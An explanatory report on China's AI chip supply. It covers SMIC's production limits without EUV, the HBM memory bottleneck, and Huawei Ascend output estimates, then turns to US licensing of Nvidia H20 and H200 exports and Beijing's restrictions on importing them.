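# Imported and Foreign-Hosted Nvidia Chips as a Supplement to China's Own AI Chip Output

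## What China's chip factories can supply and why its AI firms look abroad

Chinese AI companies get computing power in four ways. They buy chips made in China, above all Huawei's Ascend line. They import chips from the American designer Nvidia, with whatever permission the US government requires at the time. Some use Nvidia chips that were smuggled into the country without that permission. Some rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad and use them remotely.

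The United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China since 2022. It also restricts sales of the machines that make such chips, as do the Netherlands and Japan, so Chinese factories build AI processors with older equipment. Their output has grown quickly but still falls far short of what Chinese developers want. Estimates of the shortfall vary widely, mostly because they treat memory differently. In 2026, memory is the main limit on Chinese AI chip production, and the factories could probably make several times as many processors as they can find memory for.

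### Making chips without EUV machines

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features, as the Dutch company ASML explains in *Light and lasers*, and smaller features allow more transistors in the same space. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres; extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML makes EUV machines for sale, and the Dutch government has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. Chinese factories instead use immersion DUV machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They compensate for the longer wavelength by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning.

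The extra passes are expensive. A 7-nanometre chip (the number names a manufacturing generation, not a length on the chip) takes more than 80 lithography steps. With DUV, each of the dozen or so finest layers needs two to four exposures, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres (2026). They estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is also developing a 5-nanometre process. They put its cost at 40–50% above TSMC's and its yield, the share of chips that work, at as low as 20%.

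SMIC has still advanced further than many people expected. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. They found that its transistors, made without EUV, are packed about as densely as those in TSMC's N6. But N6 is several generations old, and reaching that density made SMIC's process more complex, less power-efficient and harder to control.

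TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) doubts that SMIC's N+3 process is viable for data-centre chips, because yields would be too low. Larger pieces of silicon do have lower yields, since defects scatter across a wafer and a larger piece is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, calculates that a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone processors usable would leave only 12% of 800 mm² ones. The same arithmetic gives about 18% for a piece of 665 mm², the size Huawei used in its 2025 Ascend, and 35% for one of 400 mm², the size in its 2026 model. Huawei probably shrank the silicon to improve yields, and according to Epoch AI the smaller version has been in mass production on N+3 since early 2026. Low yields therefore affect the cost of the parts more than whether SMIC can make them at all.

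China is not short of DUV machines either. Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, about 90 machines, which Fedasiuk and Torres think could process several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that these sales were legal because only the most advanced immersion models are banned for the whole country, while the ban on older models covers only named companies. But the machines need servicing by ASML's engineers about every six months, and CNAS argues that ending this service would badly degrade the fleet within a year.

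Chinese replacements for foreign lithography machines are coming slowly. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. James (2026) put Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A Chinese start-up has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises a commercial product in three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, the experts Jo (2026) interviewed doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

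### Two dies, eight stacks of memory

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is made of ordinary memory dies and holds 16 gigabytes, so the package holds 128 gigabytes.

In rough outline, a contract chipmaker prints the logic dies, cuts them from the wafer and discards the bad ones. A memory company makes the memory dies, thins them, stacks them and wires them together vertically. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of very fine wires that carry data between them. Some packages fail at this last stage, and the good parts inside them are lost too.

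The scarcer ingredient therefore decides how many chips come out:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

The researcher Erich Grunewald starts his estimate for 2026 with about 9.4 million logic dies, enough for 4.7 million packages. At a packaging yield of 70%, these would give about 3.3 million finished chips. But Grunewald expects only about 7 million HBM stacks, enough for 875,000 packages, of which roughly 600,000 would work.

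Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about memory in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. They estimated this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, assuming no packaging losses. At Grunewald's 70% packaging yield, it would be enough for 175,000.

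These forecasts differ by a factor of more than three, but the conclusion about memory hardly depends on which is right. Even under the higher one, China would have enough memory for only 1.75 million dies, less than a fifth of the 9.4 million Grunewald estimates, so memory would still set the limit if that estimate were five times too high. Using every die would take almost 38 million HBM stacks. As further evidence, Patel and colleagues note that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

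Until recently, foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covered the gap. Nearly all the world's HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, announced limits on HBM sales to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. They count 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei used much of this stockpile in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use the rest in 2026.

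Chinese memory makers are not ready to replace foreign suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In late October 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced grade, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like the older HBM3. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

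The memory shortage is already affecting buyers. Huawei raised the indicated price of its newest card, the Ascend 950DT, by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters reporting cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Huawei has also reportedly told some clients to find their own high-bandwidth memory, or HBM (Stan, *HBM smuggling*, 2026).

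### Units for comparing unlike chips

Some AI chips do several times the work of others, so chip supply is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips. A chip's H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored in eight binary digits. AI models can work with numbers this short, and chips process them faster than longer ones.

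American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so:

- Ascend 950DT: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP
- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP
- 8,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 0.51 H100e

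Some estimates use Nvidia's newer B300 as the unit instead. One B300 equals about 3.8 H200s in raw arithmetic, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so one B300-equivalent is also about 3.8 H100e. This conversion is approximate, and Epoch AI puts the B300 at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives 54,000 TPP, or 3.4 times the H100.

These units all measure arithmetic and leave out memory, which matters because training and inference strain different parts of a chip. Training builds a model by processing long stretches of text together, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many operations, and the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. Inference runs the finished model for users in two stages. In "prefill", the chip reads the user's whole prompt at once, which is also mostly arithmetic. In "decode", it writes the answer one token (a word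 or piece of a word) at a time, and it has to read the model's stored numbers from memory again for every token.

A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A 950DT must read all of it to write one token for one user, which takes 25 milliseconds at 4 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. A processor with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would write no faster. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users with each pass through the model, but the chip must still read each user's conversation separately.

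| Chip | Peak arithmetic (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 8.0 |

The 950DT performs like half an H100 in training and slightly better than a full one in decode. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, is a more extreme case, with less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput but more memory bandwidth. The table also shows how Huawei has adapted to the memory shortage. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies, but Huawei appears to give the 950PR a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. It sells the 950PR for prefill, where slower memory matters least, and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The older 910C has more arithmetic throughput than either, at about 0.8 H100e by Epoch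 AI's totals, because its dies are much larger.

### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips during the year, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expected Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, and each would have, on average, roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

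At first sight 1.5 million chips is hard to square with Grunewald's 600,000. The difference lies mostly in what the two estimates count. Epoch AI arrives at its total by following the memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which need no HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, from the foreign stockpile and from HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, with HBM smuggled in 2026

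Without the 950PRs, 750,000 chips remain, not far from Grunewald's figure. Patel and colleagues had predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall in 2026. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. A processor used only for prefill avoided part of that objection.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look like the least certain figure, because Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Still, without the 320,000 950DTs, the total would drop by only about 160,000 H100e, and Huawei's share would be about 3% instead of 4%.

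Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. The B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia releases its next generations. Lithography explains part of the gap. TSMC will fit about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre of Nvidia's next processor, while SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million. Huawei's lower prices make up for some of the difference. Epoch AI assumed $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives Nvidia 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But Huawei was quoting $37,000 for the 950DT in September, which raises the ratio above six.

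Huawei has responded by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, and its next system is planned to join 8,192, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's standard rack. This helps with work that divides into many small pieces, but it does not add to the total number of chips, and data traffic between distant parts of such a large system can become congested. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so a larger share of its chips' peak computing power probably goes unused, and the 4% figure may well make Huawei look stronger than it is.

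More memory would raise Huawei's output, but slowly. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output by then. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise the share to 11%. An optimistic scenario for 2030 puts output at 12 to 18 million H100e, still less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026. By 2030, the weakness of each chip would limit Huawei more than the supply of memory would.

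Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese HBM, so their growth partly limits Huawei's. Nvidia appeals to companies that need computing power now because one H200 does as much arithmetic as two 950DTs and runs the software that most AI engineers already know.

### Domestic share

How far Chinese AI depends on foreign chips comes down to a fraction:

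domestic share = D / (D + L + U + R)

D is computing power from Chinese-made chips, L from licensed imports (chips that entered China with any required American permission), U from unlicensed imports (smuggled chips), and R from remote access (chips that Chinese companies rent abroad). All four must be in the same unit. An estimate that leaves out a foreign source overstates the domestic share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 30, L is 40, U is 10 and R is 20. The domestic share is 30%, but an analyst who ignores rented chips gets 37.5%, and one who also ignores smuggled chips gets about 43%.

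D is a generous measure of Chinese output because it counts a chip as domestic if Huawei or another Chinese company made it, even with Korean memory or, as in many 910Cs, logic dies from TSMC. By Epoch AI's figures, about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Huawei is producing in 2026 depend on foreign HBM. Smuggled memory counts toward D when it is used in an Ascend, and only complete smuggled chips count toward U.

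The fraction can describe a stock, which is all the computing power that companies hold on a given date, or a flow, which is what one year adds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's stock at roughly 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, with confidence only to within a factor of ten. Huawei's 880,000 is a flow. Dividing it by the stock does not give a domestic share, because the stock built up over several years and from every source. The flow also responds much faster to policy. A year of heavy Nvidia imports can sharply reduce the domestic share of new chips while barely changing the domestic share of the whole stock.

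Rented chips need separate treatment because the Chinese company that uses them does not own them. For a stock total, R is the capacity under contract on that date; for a flow total, it is the growth in that capacity over the year. Rented capacity leaves the total as soon as the contract ends or a government orders the chips' owner to cut the connection, whereas chips that a company owns in China keep working when export rules change.

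## American decisions on selling the H20 and H200 to China

The licensed imports in that fraction depend first on decisions in Washington. BIS sets the performance levels above which a chip needs an export licence for China, and it decides how readily to grant one. From 2022 to early 2025 Nvidia designed weaker chips that needed no licence. Since April 2025 its sales of AI chips to China have depended almost entirely on licences, first for the H20 and then for the H200, which can do nearly seven times as many calculations per second.

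BIS approved exports of almost 880,000 American AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If most of them were H200s, their combined computing power is about what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. But approval only permits shipment, and Beijing has held back most of the chips. Nvidia stopped sending them in November.

### Chips designed around the thresholds

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence for any chip that reached 4,800 TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both thresholds. Nvidia kept the chip's computing speed the same, slowed its connection to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way. The slower connection slows training, when thousands of chips must keep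 exchanging results, but engineers can partly avoid the problem by arranging the work so that less data passes between chips.

BIS ended these sales after about a year. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test, so any chip with at least 4,800 TPP needed a licence, and it set lower limits for chips with high computing power relative to their silicon area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H200's figure. That gives it 2,368 TPP, just under the 2,400 at which the new controls began for a chip with that much silicon. The controls did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has, at 4 terabytes per second.

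ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many of each chip Chinese customers bought:

| Chip | Sold until | Number | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The H20 total looks small because the H100e counts only arithmetic:

- 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15 H100e for each H20
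- 1,495,352 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e

Measured by arithmetic, the 2023 controls worked. The A800s and H800s together supplied more than two-thirds as much arithmetic as the H20s, from less than a sixth as many chips. But an H20 has about 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so the same 1.5 million H20s have the same bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s, eight times the arithmetic figure. The arithmetic figure is the better guide to training, and the bandwidth figure is the better guide to the decode stage of inference. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

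### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory or connection speeds. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It published no new rule, but Nvidia disclosed both messages in a securities filing on 15 April.

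Nvidia warned in the filing that the decision could cost it up to $5.5 billion. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended on 27 April, for H20s in stock and parts it had committed to buy. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other customers for it.

Three months after stopping the sales, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, in China. The legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that some Chinese customers had received licences, but that the government had not issued a regulation requiring the 15% payment.

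The April licence requirement began at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which also gave Nvidia a new threshold to design around. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company was preparing a cheaper card for China, the RTX6000D, with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Its bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's, so it lacked the one feature that had made the H20 attractive, its high bandwidth.

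### The announcement on the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Trump had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, earlier in the autumn, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision in a BIS press release, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

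Allowing H200 sales was a much larger concession than letting H20 sales resume. The H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell in China at full speed, and has almost one and a half times the memory bandwidth. It was still a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. CNAS opposed the sales, arguing that a shortage of computing power was the main thing holding Chinese AI companies back, as some of those companies had acknowledged.

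### The January 2026 rule, condition by condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. The rule replaced this with case-by-case review for chips and buyers that meet a list of conditions. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a licence, and an application without the required certifications still faces the presumption of denial.

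Under the first condition, a chip must have less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth. The H200 is well within both limits, at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, and BIS presumably chose the limits to fit it. Nvidia's B300, at 54,000 TPP by Epoch AI's figures, exceeds both limits. The B30A, a chip with half the B300's computing power that Nvidia was developing for China in 2025, would probably exceed only the TPP limit, at 27,000 TPP.

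The new case-by-case review covers only chips exported from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), shipments to China from other countries and transfers between companies inside China still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to go to the United States before it is exported to China. The rule also keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. For example, BIS would normally refuse an H200 for a data centre that Tencent owned in Malaysia, even though it would consider one for a Tencent data centre in Shenzhen on its merits.

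Each model has its own volume cap. The total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same model shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the model's launch to the date of the licence application, so the cap does not reset each year. Since all H200s have the same TPP, their cap is half the number shipped to those American customers. It grows only if they buy more H200s, and most have already switched to newer models. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have a cap of zero, so there is no reason to design one for this route.

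Every shipment must also pass through an independent testing laboratory that is located and headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in the buyer or seller. The laboratory checks the chips' arithmetic performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed against the licence application, and it may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another. The tests can show whether an exporter has understated a chip's performance, but not who will use the chip.

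That is the purpose of the customer checks, which are the longest part of the rule. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use
- describe how the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips
- list any intended cloud customers from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran
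- verify that a buyer which rents out the chips will keep prohibited parties from using them or any algorithm trained on them

If a model was trained on the chips, cloud providers and their customers also need BIS's approval to transfer its weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) to users the licence does not name. Read literally, this would stop a developer that rents H200s in China from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS would probably struggle to enforce this because it would have to know which chips each model was trained on.

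Enforcement is the weakest part of the customer checks. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and Sanders call the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Once chips are in China, one company can pass them to another. Cloud access is even harder to police, because the rule relies on firms such as Alibaba to screen and report their own customers, while Chinese law obliges those firms to assist the country's military and security agencies. Buyers can also use shell companies. Researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Egan and Sanders suggest requiring technology that reports a chip's location, but they consider this only a partial remedy because it would not show who was using the chip over a network. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026)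 also argues that whether the controls work will depend less on how strict they are on paper than on whether anyone can audit them in China.

Trump imposed the 25% charge on 14 January in a proclamation separate from the BIS rule, as an import tariff on the H200 and MI325X. The government collects it when the chips arrive in the United States for testing, before they go on to China. CNAS thinks this may be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had raised legal doubts about the H20 arrangement. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200 in early 2026, so the tariff would be $6,750 a chip if it applied to the full price.

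### Would the sales take chips from American buyers?

The last condition requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The rule does not explain how to test either claim. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a method that separates chips Nvidia already had in stock from chips it would still have to make.

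The institute found little public evidence of a conflict for chips in stock. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Recorded sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to the newer Blackwell chips. But H200s were selling online in the United States for $30,000 to $34,000, so some American customers might have bought them at the $27,000 offered to China. Under the institute's definition, a single such customer is enough for a conflict. Because large buyers negotiate private discounts, only BIS could find out whether there were any, by asking for Nvidia's order and pricing data.

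Newly made H200s compete with better chips for TSMC's manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and HBM, all of which were sold out for much of 2026. The clearest conflict is with Nvidia's own B200, which uses the same HBM stacks. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s, which would have had 1.7 times as much total processing performance. If HBM is the limit, each new H200 sold to China reduces American computing power by more than it adds to China's.

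Nvidia's behaviour in early 2026 supports this. The company made about 250,000 more H200s for China, then reportedly halted production in early March while it waited for Beijing's approval and used the capacity for its next generation of chips. Later that month Huang said H200 production would restart. If applied strictly, the supply condition would probably limit sales to China to chips already in stock while the shortages last. The institute put that stock at no more than about 950,000 chips, including the 250,000 new ones.

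### How many chips the cap allows

No one outside Nvidia and the government knows exactly how many H200s American customers have bought, so estimates of the cap start from sales data. CNAS took Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million chips for the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, up to the end of 2025. It attributed two million of them to the H200, which customers could not deploy until the second quarter of 2024. It then estimated the American share from the location of AI supercomputers. The United States had 74.4% of the world's capacity in early 2025 and other countries apart from China had 11.5%, so roughly 85% of the chips outside China were American. The rest is arithmetic:

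- H200: 2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000
- MI325X: 97,000 H200-equivalents × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 41,000
- Total: about 890,000 H200-equivalents

The two-million figure is the least reliable part of this estimate. If Nvidia had sold only 1.5 million H200s, the same method would give a cap of about 680,000. The Institute for Progress also used past sales to estimate a cap of between 787,000 and one million H200s, which implies American purchases of 1.6 to 2 million. The two estimates are close, but both depend on outside counts of Nvidia's sales, so their agreement is not strong evidence that either is right.

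CNAS also calculated a much higher figure, 2.3 million H200-equivalents, for a case in which the administration licensed every chip below the performance ceiling, including the H100. The rule permits this, but CNAS considered it unlikely because the 25% tariff covers only the H200 and MI325X, and the government would earn nothing from the other chips. BIS wrote the cap without a vote in Congress and can rewrite it the same way, which is why CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy and not a hard limit.

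CNAS and the Institute for Progress both presented the cap as far larger than China's own output, but their comparisons now look out of date. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of its estimated cap. It averaged SemiAnalysis's forecast of 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs with Bloomberg's forecast of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a planned successor. The Institute for Progress put the cap at about four times Chinese output, which implies production of about 250,000 H200-equivalents.

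Epoch AI's September estimate for Huawei alone was 880,000 H100e. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the cap is about equal to one year of Huawei's production. The earlier forecasts did not account for the Ascend 950PR, which avoids the HBM shortage. The comparison also depends on the period, because Huawei will make more chips in 2027 while the cap will barely change. However, H200s are better suited to large training runs than the same amount of Ascend computing power, because a developer needs to connect only about half as many chips.

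### Licences in 2026

In March, BIS was still deciding how to divide the chips among buyers. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were considering a limit for each Chinese company, with AMD's chips counting toward it. The US later approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the group of licensed buyers was growing by mid-July. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company.

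Much better figures came out on 19 November 2026. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed in the law's history. Companies had applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, dates these approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026 and lists four of the buyers:

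- Tencent: 150,000 chips
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD, a carmaker: 4,000

These four account for less than a third of the total. Alibaba's allocation equals the limit officials discussed in March, but Tencent and its subsidiaries received twice as much. If BIS adopted that limit, it either made an exception for Tencent or counted the subsidiaries separately.

The approved total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. BIS may have approved applications until it reached the limit and then stopped. The match could also be a coincidence, particularly as the records may also cover chips other than H200s and MI325Xs. Companies applied for about four times the estimated cap, which shows how much more American hardware Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them, although some applications may have been for the same orders.

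EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips reached China. In calculating the domestic share, the 879,868 chips are an upper limit on what these licences could add, and each chip belongs in L only once it arrives.

The records also raised doubts about how carefully BIS had applied the customer checks. All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January rule has its own definition of a military end user and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so the approvals did not necessarily break it. More seriously,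 the committee alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible fronts for chip smugglers as intermediaries in its licensed sales.

Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) describes an earlier case that fits that concern, drawn from a New York Times investigation in early November. The Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble servers containing H200s. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, an investment firm on an American blacklist. The rule's customer and security descriptions should have exposed a buyer with no visible operations.

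Pressure from the top of the agency may be part of the explanation. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the day of the committee's release, summarised an investigation by the technology news site The Information. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the site that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 exports faster, and two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over the objections of other government departments. If their account is accurate, case-by-case review was less independent than the rule implies. It would also mean that BIS was still issuing licences well after May, so total approvals by November were higher than 879,868 and may have passed the estimated cap. That would not in itself breach the rule, which limits the number of chips exported, not the number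 approved.

By then Nvidia had stopped using the licences. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

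Nvidia's decision did not change the January rule, under which BIS could still approve applications. It is unclear whether the government has changed H200 licensing since 19 November. That day's remote-access rule concerns chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The clearest pressure to change the H200 policy comes from Congress. Stanciuc reported that lawmakers were moving to tighten the controls.

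## How Beijing limits Nvidia purchases and what has been delivered

A sale needs both an American licence and the Chinese government's permission to import the chips, which Beijing has mostly refused or delayed since mid-2025. BIS approved 879,868 chips for China in the six months to May 2026, but only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by early November, according to the best available estimate. Those H200s have less than 5% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

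Sales of the H20 had already shown how much depends on Beijing. Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume them, and some Chinese customers soon had licences. In late August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5% of that estimate, according to VectorShift's summary of the next earnings call. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Washington was partly responsible because it had not settled how to collect its 15% share, but Chinese regulators had also discouraged companies from buying the chips that summer.

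### How Chinese regulators block a purchase

Chinese regulators have taken at least seven measures against Nvidia's chips but announced only the first. Journalists reported the others, citing unnamed sources.

| Measure | Date | Chinese agency | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons over alleged security flaws in the H20 | 31 July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Official announcement |
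| Notices discouraging H20 purchases | August 2025 | Several, not all identified | Press reports |
| Instruction to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D | September 2025 | CAC | Press reports |
| Tighter customs checks on Nvidia chips | October 2025 | Customs | Press reports |
| Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | November 2025 | Not identified | Press reports |
| Refusal to let H200s through customs | January 2026 | Customs | Press reports |
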